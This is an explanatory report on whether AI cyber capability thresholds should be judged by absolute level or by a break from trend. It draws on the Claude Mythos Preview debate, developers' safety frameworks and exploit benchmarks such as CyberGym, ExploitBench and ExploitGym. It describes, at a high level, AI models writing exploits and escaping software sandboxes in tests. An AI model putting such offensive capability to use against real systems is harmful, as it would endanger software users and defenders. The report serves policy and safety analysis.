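# Should AI cyber capability thresholds be judged by continuity or by absolute level?

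## What does it mean to judge a threshold by trend or by level?

A cyber capability threshold is a stated level of hacking ability at which an AI developer or a government requires safeguards, restrictions or a halt. In April 2026 a public argument began over how to judge whether a model is dangerous enough to restrict. On 7 April the AI company Anthropic said that it would not put its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, on general release, largely because of the model's skill at breaking into software. *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company's announcement, described "a leap in these cyber skills". Anthropic offered the model to eleven launch partners and about forty other organisations so that they could repair important software first. Critics replied that Mythos Preview only continued an existing trend. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called it "incrementally better than previous recent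 models" in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*.

That exchange reflects two views of what justifies holding a model back. On the level view, a dangerous absolute ability is enough, however smoothly the field reached it. On the jump view, a restriction needs a sharp break from the existing trend, because smooth progress gives nobody a new reason to act. Few of the critics stated the jump view outright, but anyone who answers "too dangerous" with "only incremental" implies it.

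### Flaws, exploits and frameworks

A vulnerability is a weakness in a system that an attacker could use. NIST, the US standards institute, defines the term in its glossary to include weak procedures and controls as well as bad code. An exploit is a tool, usually software, that takes advantage of the weakness. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maintainers do not know about, so no fix exists. The name refers to the number of days they have had to prepare one.

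Finding a software flaw and exploiting it are different skills. If a program reserves a small space in memory for a user's name but never checks the name's length, a long name can spill into adjacent memory. Vulnerability discovery is noticing the missing check. Exploit development is writing an input that spills over precisely enough to crash the program or, much worse, make it run the attacker's own instructions. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by a research group that measures AI progress, makes the same distinction and notes that an attack needs both. The same person doesn't have to do both, because if a flaw is already public and the victim has not installed the fix, the attacker only has to write the exploit.

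AI models have been much better at finding software flaws than at exploiting them. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.6, the company's best model before Mythos Preview, found a batch of flaws in the Firefox browser but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. In *On Anthropic’s Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier saw this difference as a temporary advantage for defenders, who only need a model to find a flaw before they can fix it, while attackers must also exploit it. So anyone who writes a cyber threshold has to specify which skill it covers.

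Developers set out their thresholds in safety frameworks, published policies that link each threshold to the safeguards it requires. The trigger is the test result or judgement that puts a requirement into effect. Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has a threshold for models that automate AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace the company's whole research staff at a competitive cost, which is a matter of level, or if automation roughly doubles the pace of AI progress, which is a matter of trend. For Mythos Preview, the trigger was a judgement, because the model was too capable for the automated tasks that Anthropic once used to rule the danger out. The officer in charge of the policy relied on what staff saw of the model in their daily work and concluded that it had not crossed the threshold.

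Anthropic decided to withhold Mythos Preview, but wrote in a footnote to the system card that its policy had not required this. The two sides in the April argument could not settle it by checking whether the model met a written condition, so they argued about what that condition should be.

### The two tests in symbols

Suppose that a single number, c, measures a model's hacking ability, and that L is the score at which the ability becomes dangerous. A model meets the level test when

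c ≥ L

The jump test requires a trend line fitted to earlier models. Let p be the score that the line predicts for the day of the model's release, s the slope of the line in points per month, and J the number of months that counts as a sharp break. A model meets the jump test when

(c − p) / s > J

The left-hand side, months ahead of trend, is how much earlier the model reached its score than the line predicted. Dividing by the slope converts points, which mean little outside their own scale, into months.

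In an invented example, the level threshold L is 100, the trend's slope s is 2 points a month, and the jump threshold J is 6 months. One model scores 101 when the trend predicted 101. It is zero months ahead of the trend but has crossed L, so it meets only the level test. Another model scores 80 when the trend predicted 66. It is (80 − 66) / 2 = 7 months ahead, so it meets the jump test, but it is still 20 points short of L. A developer who used only the jump test would release the first model and withhold the second, even though the first is more capable.

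The seven months still matter. Before the jump, anyone who trusted the trend would have expected a score of 100 in 17 months. If later models improve from 80 at the old rate, they will reach 100 in 10 months. The jump test detects this loss of warning time, which a defender has good reason to care about even while the model itself is below the danger line.

Dividing by s also makes jumps harder to register when the trend is steep, which is when dangerous levels are coming soonest. On a trend of 7 points a month, the same 14-point surplus is a lead of only 2 months, so the model fails the jump test even though the field is approaching L three and a half times as fast. Philip Fox made a related point about Mythos Preview in *5 Takes on Mythos*: if the model was on trend after all, "this just shows how steep the trendline is".

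Both tests require difficult judgments. For the level test, someone has to decide which benchmark score is dangerous, and the scores alone do not settle that. The jump test avoids this decision by comparing scores with a trend, but someone still has to choose which models to include in the trend, where it starts and what shape of curve to draw.

### Three claims inside "not a jump"

People who said that Mythos Preview was not a jump meant at least three different things. The computer scientist Cal Newport made all three claims in his essay *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, as if they all supported the same conclusion.

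He began by claiming that the ability was not new in kind. In a 2024 test, GPT-4 had exploited 87% of the known vulnerabilities it was given, while GPT-3.5 had exploited almost none. Opus 4.6 had already found more than 500 zero-days. These results are good evidence that earlier models could do this sort of thing. But whether an ability is new in kind depends heavily on how it is described, since a description can be narrow enough that almost any new model does something new, or broad enough that none does. For example, an AI had found an unknown flaw by 2024, as Fox noted, but none had completed the UK AI Security Institute's 32-step simulated attack on a company network before Mythos Preview.

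Newport next claimed that the model was not ahead of trend. He compared its score of 83.1% on a well-known cybersecurity benchmark with 66.6% for Opus 4.6, and called the difference "solid incremental progress". But the gap between two models' scores is not enough to determine how far the model was from the trend. That also requires p, how much of the gain the trend line had already predicted, and s, how fast the line was rising.

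Whether a model breaks the trend also depends on whose models the trend covers. In *Claude Mythos #3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported a calculation by the technologist Ramez Naam, who placed Mythos Preview on a general index of AI capability that covers much more than hacking. Naam found that the model broke the trend of Anthropic's own releases but not the trend across all laboratories, because Claude models had gone from trailing OpenAI's to leading them narrowly. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt disputed whether the analysis meant anything, but it still illustrates how the same score can be a leap against one baseline and routine against another. Epoch AI later fitted a trend across laboratories for hacking specifically and put the model about seven months ahead of it.

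Newport's remaining claim was that Mythos Preview was not beyond what others already offered. He cited Stanislav Fort of the security company AISLE, who had tested eight cheap open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) on one of Anthropic's showcase flaws, in the operating system FreeBSD. All eight found it. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because AISLE gave the models the vulnerable function directly, often with hints, according to its own report, which a reader quotes in a comment beneath Newport's essay. A real search starts from a full codebase. The experiment also tested only finding the flaw, which is the easier half of an attack. Anthropic had taken the opposite position before the launch, in a draft announcement that leaked to Fortune and was quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). The draft described the model as "currently far ahead of any other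 AI model in cyber capabilities".

These claims can be true or false independently. Two rival companies might release models well above the trend in the same month, in which case neither model offers anything the other lacks. A model might also be exactly on the trend line and still be the best available at hacking, as the newest model on a rising trend generally is.

These claims also matter for different decisions. If the ability is old in kind, defenders have had notice that it exists. If it is on trend, they could have roughly predicted when it would arrive. If a competitor already sells the same thing, keeping one model back protects little. None of this is a reason to think the model is below L. Schneier, for example, accepted that AISLE had replicated the finds with older models, but he still thought the people who were panicking were right about the problem. He wrote that the sea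 change might have come six months earlier or might be six months away. The podcast host Rob Wiblin stated the level view more directly in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, arguing that what counts for society's response is "its absolute ability and the trend we're on, not its relative ability".

### How big is a discontinuity?

The jump test still lacks a value for J, and the obvious place to look for one is the history of technology. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020), by the research group AI Impacts, covers 38 historical trends, from the height of buildings to the power of explosives, and measures each break in years of progress at the previous rate. In its worked example, a quantity stood at 600 units five years ago and had been growing by 2 units a year when a new invention takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of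 progress at the old rate. Five of those years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years. This is equivalent to the jump test, since continuing the old trend would have given 610 units, and (800 − 610) / 2 is also 95.

The researchers classed breaks of ten years or more as "substantial" and breaks of a hundred years or more as "large". Of the 38 trends, 20 had at least one substantial break and 15 had at least one large one. Those proportions are high because the team looked for trends that seemed likely to contain breaks. Many of the breaks also appeared in data so irregular that an outlying point was not surprising, so the team called a break "robust" only if it clearly departed from an established trend. Only ten events produced a break that was both large and robust. One was the development of nuclear weapons, a jump of roughly 7,000 years of progress in explosive power per unit of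 weight. The ratings of chess programs, by contrast, never departed from trend by more than ten years between 1984 and 2018.

The measured size of a jump depends a great deal on researchers' choices, such as which trend to compare it with. The steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It was some 400 years ahead of an exponential trend, but only 11 or 13 years ahead of the steeper hyperbolic curve that naval ships of the period had been following.

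The choice of what to measure matters just as much. The first transatlantic telegraph, in 1858, was a break of about 2,000 years in the speed of sending a 140-character message. But it took 16 hours to transmit 98 words, and Grace (2020) calculated in *Discontinuous progress in history* that a ship would have been faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. AI Impacts notes in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* that a count going from zero to one is a break of infinitely many years, which is why "the first model ever to do this" is weak evidence about a trend.

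Steady progress on some measures can produce a sudden jump on another. Early aeroplanes improved steadily in speed and range, but for years they could not fly far enough to cross the Atlantic, so their speed did not affect the record for crossing it. When their range reached the necessary 1,600 miles or so in 1919, years of gains in speed showed up in the record at once, and the crossing was about four times as fast as the best liner's. Hacking is similar because an attack fails if any necessary step fails. Steady gains at each step could therefore cause a sudden rise in completed attacks, and a jump test would give different results depending on whether the scores counted steps or whole attacks.

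AI Impacts chose a ten-year cut-off because it wanted to know whether advanced AI might arrive abruptly enough to surprise everyone and shift power. Some of the records it compared covered thousands of years. By that standard, the seven months that Epoch AI measured for Mythos Preview are not a discontinuity. Hardly any AI hacking score could be one, because Epoch AI's trend line goes back only to early 2025.

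A restriction on a hacking model, by contrast, is meant to give defenders time to repair software before attackers get the same tool. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for such dangers, expected other companies to release comparable models within six to 18 months, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*. If defenders have only that long, losing seven months is serious. A sensible J for hacking would have to be based on how long repairs take, which is weeks or months.

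## What do developers' written thresholds ask for?

Most cyber thresholds that AI developers have published describe in words what a dangerous model could do, with no numbers such as a score L. Someone at the company has to decide whether a particular model fits the description.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for hacking, High and Critical. Both concern severe harm, which OpenAI defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A High capability significantly increases the risk of such harm through an existing route. A Critical capability opens a new kind of route with no ready precedent. OpenAI still applied this wording in September 2026, although it was already preparing a new version in August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls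 as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations. It could do this by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", or by automating the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities", meaning flaws that an attacker could use in practice. OpenAI then has to tighten security around the model and put safeguards against misuse in place before releasing it. A forum critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objected that AI might massively boost human hackers before it automates anything. That is a fair complaint about the two examples, but the rule introduces them with "including by", so a model could also reach High by removing a bottleneck in another way.

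A model reaches Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- Using tools but "without human intervention", it can find zero-days of every severity and turn them into "functional" exploits. It must be able to do this in many critical systems that are in real use and "hardened", or well defended.
- It can devise novel strategies for attacking hardened targets and carry them out from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

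If a model meets either condition, OpenAI commits to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The first condition combines vulnerability discovery with exploit development. The second covers planning and running an operation, and a model could arguably meet it without finding any new flaw. OpenAI's examples of novel operations include new methods of command-and-control, which is how an attacker directs compromised machines.

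Almost every word in these conditions leaves the assessor something to decide; "many", for example, has no number attached. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that a model had reached Critical for the first time. The expert-led tests it described were on a hardened browser and operating system, so someone had to judge how far success there would carry over to other systems.

Whether a target counts as "hardened" depends on which defences are in use. A browser may have every available patch and run web pages in a sandbox, an isolated area that limits what malicious code can reach. A company network may also have staff watching for intruders. A model that defeats the browser could still be caught by the staff. The High level refers to "reasonably hardened" targets, so the assessor also has to decide how to distinguish those from hardened ones.

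"Without human intervention" has to allow some human involvement, because somebody must choose the target and connect the tools. The assessor must decide whether it also allows a person to restart a stalled run or tell the model that its exploit didn't work. In September, OpenAI paraphrased the condition more loosely as "without a person guiding each step". A model that needs a hint every few hours meets the paraphrased condition but arguably not the original.

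Scores do play a part in the decision. OpenAI starts with automated tests, each of which has an "indicative threshold", a result chosen in advance as a sign that the model may have reached a capability level. If the results are unclear, experts can test the model in more depth. A group of company leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, then weighs all the evidence and makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how it complies with Californian and European law, OpenAI says that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out.

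### Ability, comparison and harm

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) collects other developers' thresholds as of January 2026. Some describe an absolute ability, some compare the model with what attackers already have, and some refer to the harm that would follow. Several combine more than one of these.

Google defines its threshold, cyber uplift level 1, mostly by harm. Uplift is how much more a person can do with a model than without it. A model crosses the threshold if it gives enough uplift with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". No particular skill is specified. Two assessors could therefore agree about everything a model can do and still disagree about whether it has crossed the threshold, because they expect different numbers of people to misuse it.

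To meet Amazon's critical threshold, a model must enable a moderately skilled user, with roughly an undergraduate's understanding of offensive hacking, to discover new, high-value flaws and automate their exploitation. The uplift must also be material and "beyond other publicly available research or tools".

Meta begins with outcomes. One is the automated takeover of a corporate-scale network that follows best practice, such as full patching and multi-factor login. Another is the automated discovery and reliable exploitation of critical zero-days in popular software before defenders can find and patch them. Meta's scenario for this second outcome is much closer to something an assessor could test, because it specifies flaws that would take expert human teams a month or more to find, on average, and a cost significantly below the black-market price.

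| Threshold | Absolute ability | Comparison with existing means | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Automates attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Removes "existing bottlenecks" | More attacks of existing kinds, described beside the threshold |
| OpenAI, Critical | Develops zero-day exploits for many hardened systems, or runs novel attacks from a high-level goal | None | Catastrophe caused by a single actor, described beside the threshold |
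| Google, cyber uplift level 1 | None specified | Gives "sufficient uplift" | Additional harm at severe scale |
| Amazon, critical | Enables a moderately skilled person to find valuable flaws and automate their exploitation | Exceeds public research and tools | None specified |
| Meta, zero-day outcome | Finds and exploits flaws that take experts a month | Costs much less than the black market | Attackers exploit critical flaws before defenders can patch them |

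One of the coding company Magic's threshold conditions is that the model makes it at least ten times cheaper for an expert attacker to discover zero-days or break critical infrastructure. By contrast, Jackson and colleagues found that Cohere, Naver and Nvidia acknowledged cyber risk without specifying any threshold, and that xAI relied on a "basic refusal policy".

Amazon's test depends on c − b, where c is the model's score and b is the score of the best tool attackers can already get. The jump test instead depends on c − p, where p is the score the trend predicted. Suppose a model scores 101, exactly as the trend predicted, and the best public tool scores 85. The model gives attackers an uplift of 16 points, but it is zero months ahead of trend. If a rival had released an equally good model the week before, the uplift would also be zero, however steep or smooth the trend.

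OpenAI uses comparisons at two other points. It tracks a category of risk only if the harm is "net new", meaning that nobody could cause it without frontier AI, using tools such as those available in 2021. Fixing the date keeps the baseline from rising as AI tools improve. The second comparison comes after a threshold has been crossed. If a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own, but only if the change does not meaningfully increase overall risk, OpenAI announces it publicly, and its safeguards remain more protective than the rival's. The definitions of High and Critical stay the same.

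### Anthropic's missing cyber threshold

Anthropic's main policy had no formal cyber threshold when the company withheld Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and it still has none. The current version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and the policy's web page, updated on 2 December, still lists that version as the latest (Anthropic, 2026). Two of the policy's four thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems with enough access and independence to carry out sabotage, and one concerns automated research. Anthropic assessed Mythos Preview against the same four risks in the model's system card.

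An earlier version of Anthropic's policy did mention hacking. Jackson and colleagues quote version 2.2, from May 2025, on the ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks", though they list no risk level for it. The current text doesn't include that description. Anthropic rewrote the whole policy on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the Mythos announcement, and presumably removed the description then, since its changelog mentions no later change to cyber thresholds.

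Anthropic does grade hacking ability in tiers in its Frontier Compliance Framework, a separate document that it publishes to comply with a Californian law. Jackson and colleagues note that these tiers are not explicitly linked to thresholds.

The Responsible Scaling Policy did leave Anthropic free to withhold the model. On 2 April, five days before the announcement, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it could pause development whenever it thought this appropriate, even where the policy did not require it. This let the company act on a danger that its thresholds did not cover. It also means that the policy contains no written condition that outsiders can use to predict how Anthropic will treat its next model that is strong at hacking.

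A formal threshold would also bind Anthropic less than it would have before the rewrite. The company used to commit to reducing the risks from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever its competitors did. It now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following those recommendations unilaterally.

### How precise are the thresholds?

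*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. The paper also found that thresholds often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without tying them to a measurable condition.

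The benchmark was demanding, since a company that copied the best practice of every competitor would still have scored only 54%. The scores cover whole frameworks, so they are only indirect evidence about the cyber thresholds. The study also predates Anthropic's rewrite. But the complaint about wording clearly applies to cyber. Google's threshold depends on "sufficient" uplift and "severe" scale, and Amazon's on "material" uplift.

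Comparing OpenAI's two documents supports the same conclusion. Its Critical level and the top cyber tier of its legal framework describe a dangerous model in almost identical words. But the first document concerns harms of hundreds of billions of dollars, while OpenAI sets the threshold in the second at 50 deaths or $1 billion. If OpenAI had worked out how capable a model must be to cause each level of harm, it probably wouldn't have arrived at nearly the same description for both.

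Vague wording makes frameworks harder to enforce. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues point out that the law doesn't make clear what counts as a violation. Jackson and colleagues argue that thresholds should be quantitative so that people know when they are getting close. The earlier example set the danger level at 100, so we could calculate that a jump had cut the warning from 17 months to 10, but nobody can do that calculation for a threshold worded as "many hardened real-world critical systems".

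A precise number can still be wrong. Anthropic dropped its prespecified tests in 2024 because they could miss emerging risks or give a warning well before a model reached the level of real concern. A fixed pass mark is useful only if its test is accurate, and the company found that the most accurate tests changed often.

### Where change over time comes in

Developers have rules about change, but most of these only determine when to test a model. From October 2024, Anthropic's policy called for a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, or after six months of accumulated improvements made after a model's main training. Effective compute combines the amount of computation with the efficiency of the algorithms, so tripling both produces a ninefold increase. Anthropic lengthened the interval from three months to six because teams were prioritizing frequent evaluations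 over thorough ones.

The first version of the policy also required a sixfold buffer between the models under test and the danger level. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish this buffer. It judged the risk minimal for the time being because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale. Smooth progress makes it safer to leave gaps between tests, since a sudden jump could take a model past the danger level before anyone tests it again.

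Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months. It publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than those it has analysed. The clause that sets this condition mentions weapons, misalignment and automated research, but not hacking.

OpenAI tests every frontier model it plans to release externally and some other systems, including updates that bring "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". The provision for updates is the closest its framework comes to a jump test, since an increase is unexpected only relative to a forecast. But such an increase triggers an evaluation, and OpenAI restricts the updated model only if that evaluation shows it has reached High or Critical.

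After a large change, the last measurement of c is out of date, so the developer has to test again and check whether the new measurement reaches L. If L is 100, a model that jumps from 66 to 80 needs a new test but can then be released, while a model that rises from 99 to 101 needs restricting, even though it might not trigger a rule based on change. This is a good reason to test every frontier model, not just those that seem to have improved a lot.

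A developer can sensibly order a new test on much weaker evidence than it would need to withhold a model. An unnecessary test uses up staff time, but restricting a model without good reason takes a useful tool away from everyone, including defenders who would have used it to fix software.

Some rules also call for preparation before a model reaches a threshold. In 2024 Anthropic changed its threshold for AI systems that can copy themselves and adapt, making it a checkpoint that prompted more evaluation and faster work on safeguards but no automatic restriction. OpenAI starts work on safeguards once a model appears likely to cross a threshold, before formally deciding that it has crossed it. In a post on cyber resilience, OpenAI said it expected its models to continue on their existing trajectory, so it was planning as though each new model could reach High. OpenAI thus treated a steady trend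 as a reason to prepare early, whereas on the jump view such a trend is no new reason to act.

### Is a break from trend ever required?

None of these cyber thresholds requires a break from trend. Two developers have written such a condition, but for AI that automates AI research. Under OpenAI's framework, a model is Critical in this area if it produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. Anthropic's condition is the doubling in the pace of AI progress mentioned earlier. In July 2026 Anthropic added that steady or slowing progress would not count, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools. It reasoned that such a trend might well continue without accelerating.

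Even for automated research, a break from trend is only one of two ways to cross Anthropic's or OpenAI's threshold. The other is to reach a set level of ability. A "superhuman research-scientist agent" would cross OpenAI's threshold, however gradually that ability arrived. The speed of progress is also part of the danger in automated research, since OpenAI fears that new risks could emerge faster than its oversight can identify them. With hacking, the direct danger is what an attacker can do with the model, and speed matters mainly because it affects how long defenders have to prepare.

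Anyone who thinks an on-trend hacking model should not be restricted is therefore asking developers to change their rules. The jump view could still be right, since companies can write bad rules. But a critic who accepts the current rules and thinks OpenAI was wrong to call a model Critical would have to show that the model's exploits fail too often to be "functional", or that its targets were not "hardened".

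## How is skill at writing exploits measured?

An assessor needs test results to judge whether a model's exploits are "functional" or its targets "hardened". Many of these results come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of automatically scored tasks. Most hacking benchmarks use real flaws that maintainers have already patched, so the researchers know what each flaw is. Benchmarks differ in how much information the model receives, which of the software's defences are on, and what counts as success, so two models can have almost equal scores on one benchmark and scores that differ tenfold on another.

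Anthropic testers Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that no public exploit benchmark was hard enough for Claude Mythos Preview when the company withheld the model in April. Two harder benchmarks, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, appeared in May, so people argued in April about whether the model was a leap without the most informative public tests.

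### Crashing a program: CyberGym

The CyberGym benchmark already existed in April, and it is the source of the 83.1% that Newport called incremental progress. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) built it from 1,507 past flaws in 188 software projects. For each flaw, the model receives the unrepaired source code and a description, typically about 24 words long, and has to write an input that crashes the program. The input counts only if it crashes the old version and not the repaired one, which is good evidence that it triggered the right flaw.

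The tasks in CyberGym are difficult. A typical project has almost 400,000 lines of code, and human experts take about five hours to reproduce a known flaw from a public report. The best result in the 2025 paper was 22%, from GPT-5 on a sample of 300 tasks. But causing a crash is only the first step in an attack, and CyberGym doesn't test whether the model can go on to take control of the machine. It also tests little vulnerability discovery, because the model is given a description of the flaw. When Wang and colleagues withheld the descriptions, GPT-4.1 reproduced only 3.5% of the flaws. A high CyberGym score therefore can't show that a model has reached a threshold that requires working exploits.

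CyberGym is also close to saturated, meaning the top models score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. Epoch AI treated 95% as a perfect score because it judged about 5% of the descriptions too vague to identify the flaw. It suspected the true maximum was even lower, because the instructions don't make clear that only the described flaw counts. By the summer, Anthropic's Mythos 5 had scored 83.8% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber 85.6%, according to Machine Heart's *How GPT‑5.5‑Cyber Beats Mythos 5 in CyberGym Benchmarks*.

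Even before saturation, the size of a gap between models depends on which version of a score one uses. In Newport's figures, Mythos Preview is 16.5 points ahead of Claude Opus 4.6. Epoch AI used a revised score of 74% for Opus 4.6, taken from a later Anthropic system card, which reduces the gap to about 9 points even though neither model had changed.

*CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), a successor benchmark built from 920 flaws, adds the tasks of finding the flaw and writing the repair. It still does not test exploitation.

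### From crash to exploit: the Firefox test

In the system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported a test of the next stage, turning a crash into an exploit. The model received 50 categories of crash that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 147. It had to write an exploit that copied a secret to another directory, which JavaScript on a web page can't normally do. Mythos Preview succeeded fully in 181 of 250 attempts (72.4%), with five attempts per category. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice (0.8%).

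Supplying the crashes was sensible because it kept differences in vulnerability discovery from affecting the result. The test is therefore better evidence than CyberGym of a leap in exploit development. But as with Newport's comparison, two scores aren't enough to tell whether the model beat the trend. The 181 successes are runs, not separate flaws, since the test had only 50 categories of crash.

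Critics objected to calling this a test of Firefox. The target was the browser's JavaScript engine, running in a container that imitated the part of Firefox that handles web pages. The container lacked the browser's sandbox and other protections. Someone who heard only "Firefox" and "72%" could easily conclude that the model broke into a fully protected browser in most attempts, which the test didn't show.

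Anthropic had explained the same limitation when it described Opus 4.6's earlier Firefox exploit. It said the exploit worked only because the testers had removed some security features, and that attacks which also escape the sandbox "are what would cause real harm". By that standard, the Firefox result shows great skill at one stage of a browser attack but provides little evidence about hardened targets, the concern of OpenAI's Critical threshold.

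### A ladder of 16 steps: ExploitBench

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) kept the standard protections on. It tests models on 41 past flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine inside Chrome, Edge and much server software. For each flaw, Google offers $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a working exploit. The model receives the source code, a short description and the fix, but no input that triggers the flaw. This is roughly the position of an attacker who studies a published fix to target people who haven't installed it. The model has 300 turns, each with one round of reasoning and one action.

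Most benchmarks record only success or failure, whereas ExploitBench awards credit for 16 steps in five tiers:

- reaching the faulty code (two steps);
- triggering the flaw (three steps);
- gaining some control inside V8's sandbox (four steps);
- gaining access to memory outside the sandbox (five steps);
- taking control of the program and running code of the attacker's choice (two steps).

Software checks each step using values that change at random, so a model can't pass by copying an address from an old exploit. These checks rejected 429 submissions that contained fixed addresses.

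All nine models reached the faulty code for nearly every flaw. Mythos Preview went on to run its own code on 18 of the 41 flaws. No other model did so under the same conditions, although GPT-5.5 managed it on one flaw when Lee and Brumley ran the model in OpenAI's coding tool. Opus 4.7 gained some control inside the sandbox on 12 flaws but never escaped it.

Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 is smaller when measured by the average number of steps. With occasional prompts to keep it on track, Mythos Preview averaged 9.90 steps out of 16 and GPT-5.5 averaged 5.51, according to The Decoder. That is less than twice as many steps, but on the public leaderboard Mythos Preview reached the top tier on 21 flaws and GPT-5.5 on two.

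A ladder score doesn't directly measure danger. Suppose that one model completes all nine steps up to the edge of the sandbox on every flaw but never escapes. It scores 9/16, or 56%, without producing a complete exploit. Another model fully exploits 23 of the 41 flaws and completes no steps on the rest. It scores 23/41, which is also 56%. A danger level L set at 56% would not distinguish the two models, although only the second gives an attacker working exploits.

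The number of complete exploits is the better measure of whether a model has reached a dangerous level. The ladder is more useful for following a trend, because it shows progress while every model's count of complete exploits is still zero.

Even a complete exploit on ExploitBench might fail in a real attack. Lee and Brumley did not test whether the exploits would work on a slightly different version of V8, or whether an attacker could use them without setting off security software. They warn against reading the scores as a success rate for real attacks.

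Cheng and colleagues also report a test that measures success in dollars. It covers 12 real attacks on smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. In simulation, Mythos Preview took $35 million, $15 million more than the next-best model. Dollars are easier to interpret than steps on a ladder, but the total depends heavily on how much money the chosen contracts held. Mythos Preview also exploited every contract in the set, so a better model could not have scored much higher.

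### A ceiling nobody knows exactly: ExploitGym

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) is much larger, with 898 past flaws: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. The model starts with the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, which CyberGym requires the model to produce itself. It then has two hours to run unauthorised code on the target and retrieve a hidden string. An AI judge checks that the model used the intended flaw, and partial progress earns no credit. The main results come from runs with the standard protections switched off.

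Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks, GPT-5.5 on 120 and Opus 4.6 on 15. For Linux, however, GPT-5.5 led 22 to 12.

Nobody has a working exploit for every task, and some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit. The researchers told Epoch AI that they thought 60 to 70% of them were exploitable. Epoch AI used the midpoint, which gives

0.65 × 898 ≈ 584 achievable tasks.

A model with 300 successes has therefore solved 300/898, or 33%, of all the tasks, but about 300/584, or 51%, of those thought achievable. If 60% of all the tasks are in fact achievable, the second figure rises to 56%, and if 70% are, it falls to 48%.

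The change of denominator shouldn't matter much for the level view. The model has written 300 working exploits either way, and what those exploits can do is a better guide to danger than the percentage. The ceiling affects a trend more as models approach it. If only 65% of the tasks are possible, scores will flatten around 65%, and someone who expected them to reach 100% could mistake this for a slowdown in progress. In June, models were still far enough from the ceiling that assuming any ceiling of 50% or more made little difference to Epoch AI's results.

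A low score is weak evidence that a model is below a dangerous level. Opus 4.7 solved only seven tasks, fewer than the older Opus 4.6, partly because it often decided that a flaw was unexploitable and stopped early. GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks on safety grounds. Time limits also hide ability. When Wang and colleagues allowed six hours, Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first 30 minutes, but Mythos Preview kept succeeding on more tasks well after the second hour.

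The researchers then turned the standard protections back on and reran the tasks each model had solved. Mythos Preview still succeeded on 45 of its 157 tasks, and GPT-5.5 on 21 of its 120. These results are more relevant to a threshold about hardened targets.

The scoring also makes the models look less dangerous than they are, because it excludes the many runs that got in through a flaw other than the intended one. With those runs included, Mythos Preview retrieved the hidden string on 226 tasks and GPT-5.5 on 210. Excluding them makes sense in a test of whether a model can exploit a particular flaw, but an attacker would accept any flaw that worked.

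### One pair of models, five different gaps

The results for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 show how much the apparent size of a jump depends on the test.

| Measure | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: flaws reproduced | 83.1% | 81.8% | 1.02 |
| ExploitGym: hidden string retrieved through any flaw | 226 | 210 | 1.08 |
| ExploitGym: intended flaw exploited | 157 | 120 | 1.3 |
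| ExploitGym: success repeated with protections on | 45 | 21 | 2.1 |
| ExploitBench: complete exploits, same conditions | 18 | 0 | No finite ratio |

Both rows are accurate, but a critic could cite the first as evidence that the models were level, and Anthropic could cite the last as evidence that they were far apart. The last row also starts from zero, and AI Impacts warned about counts of that kind.

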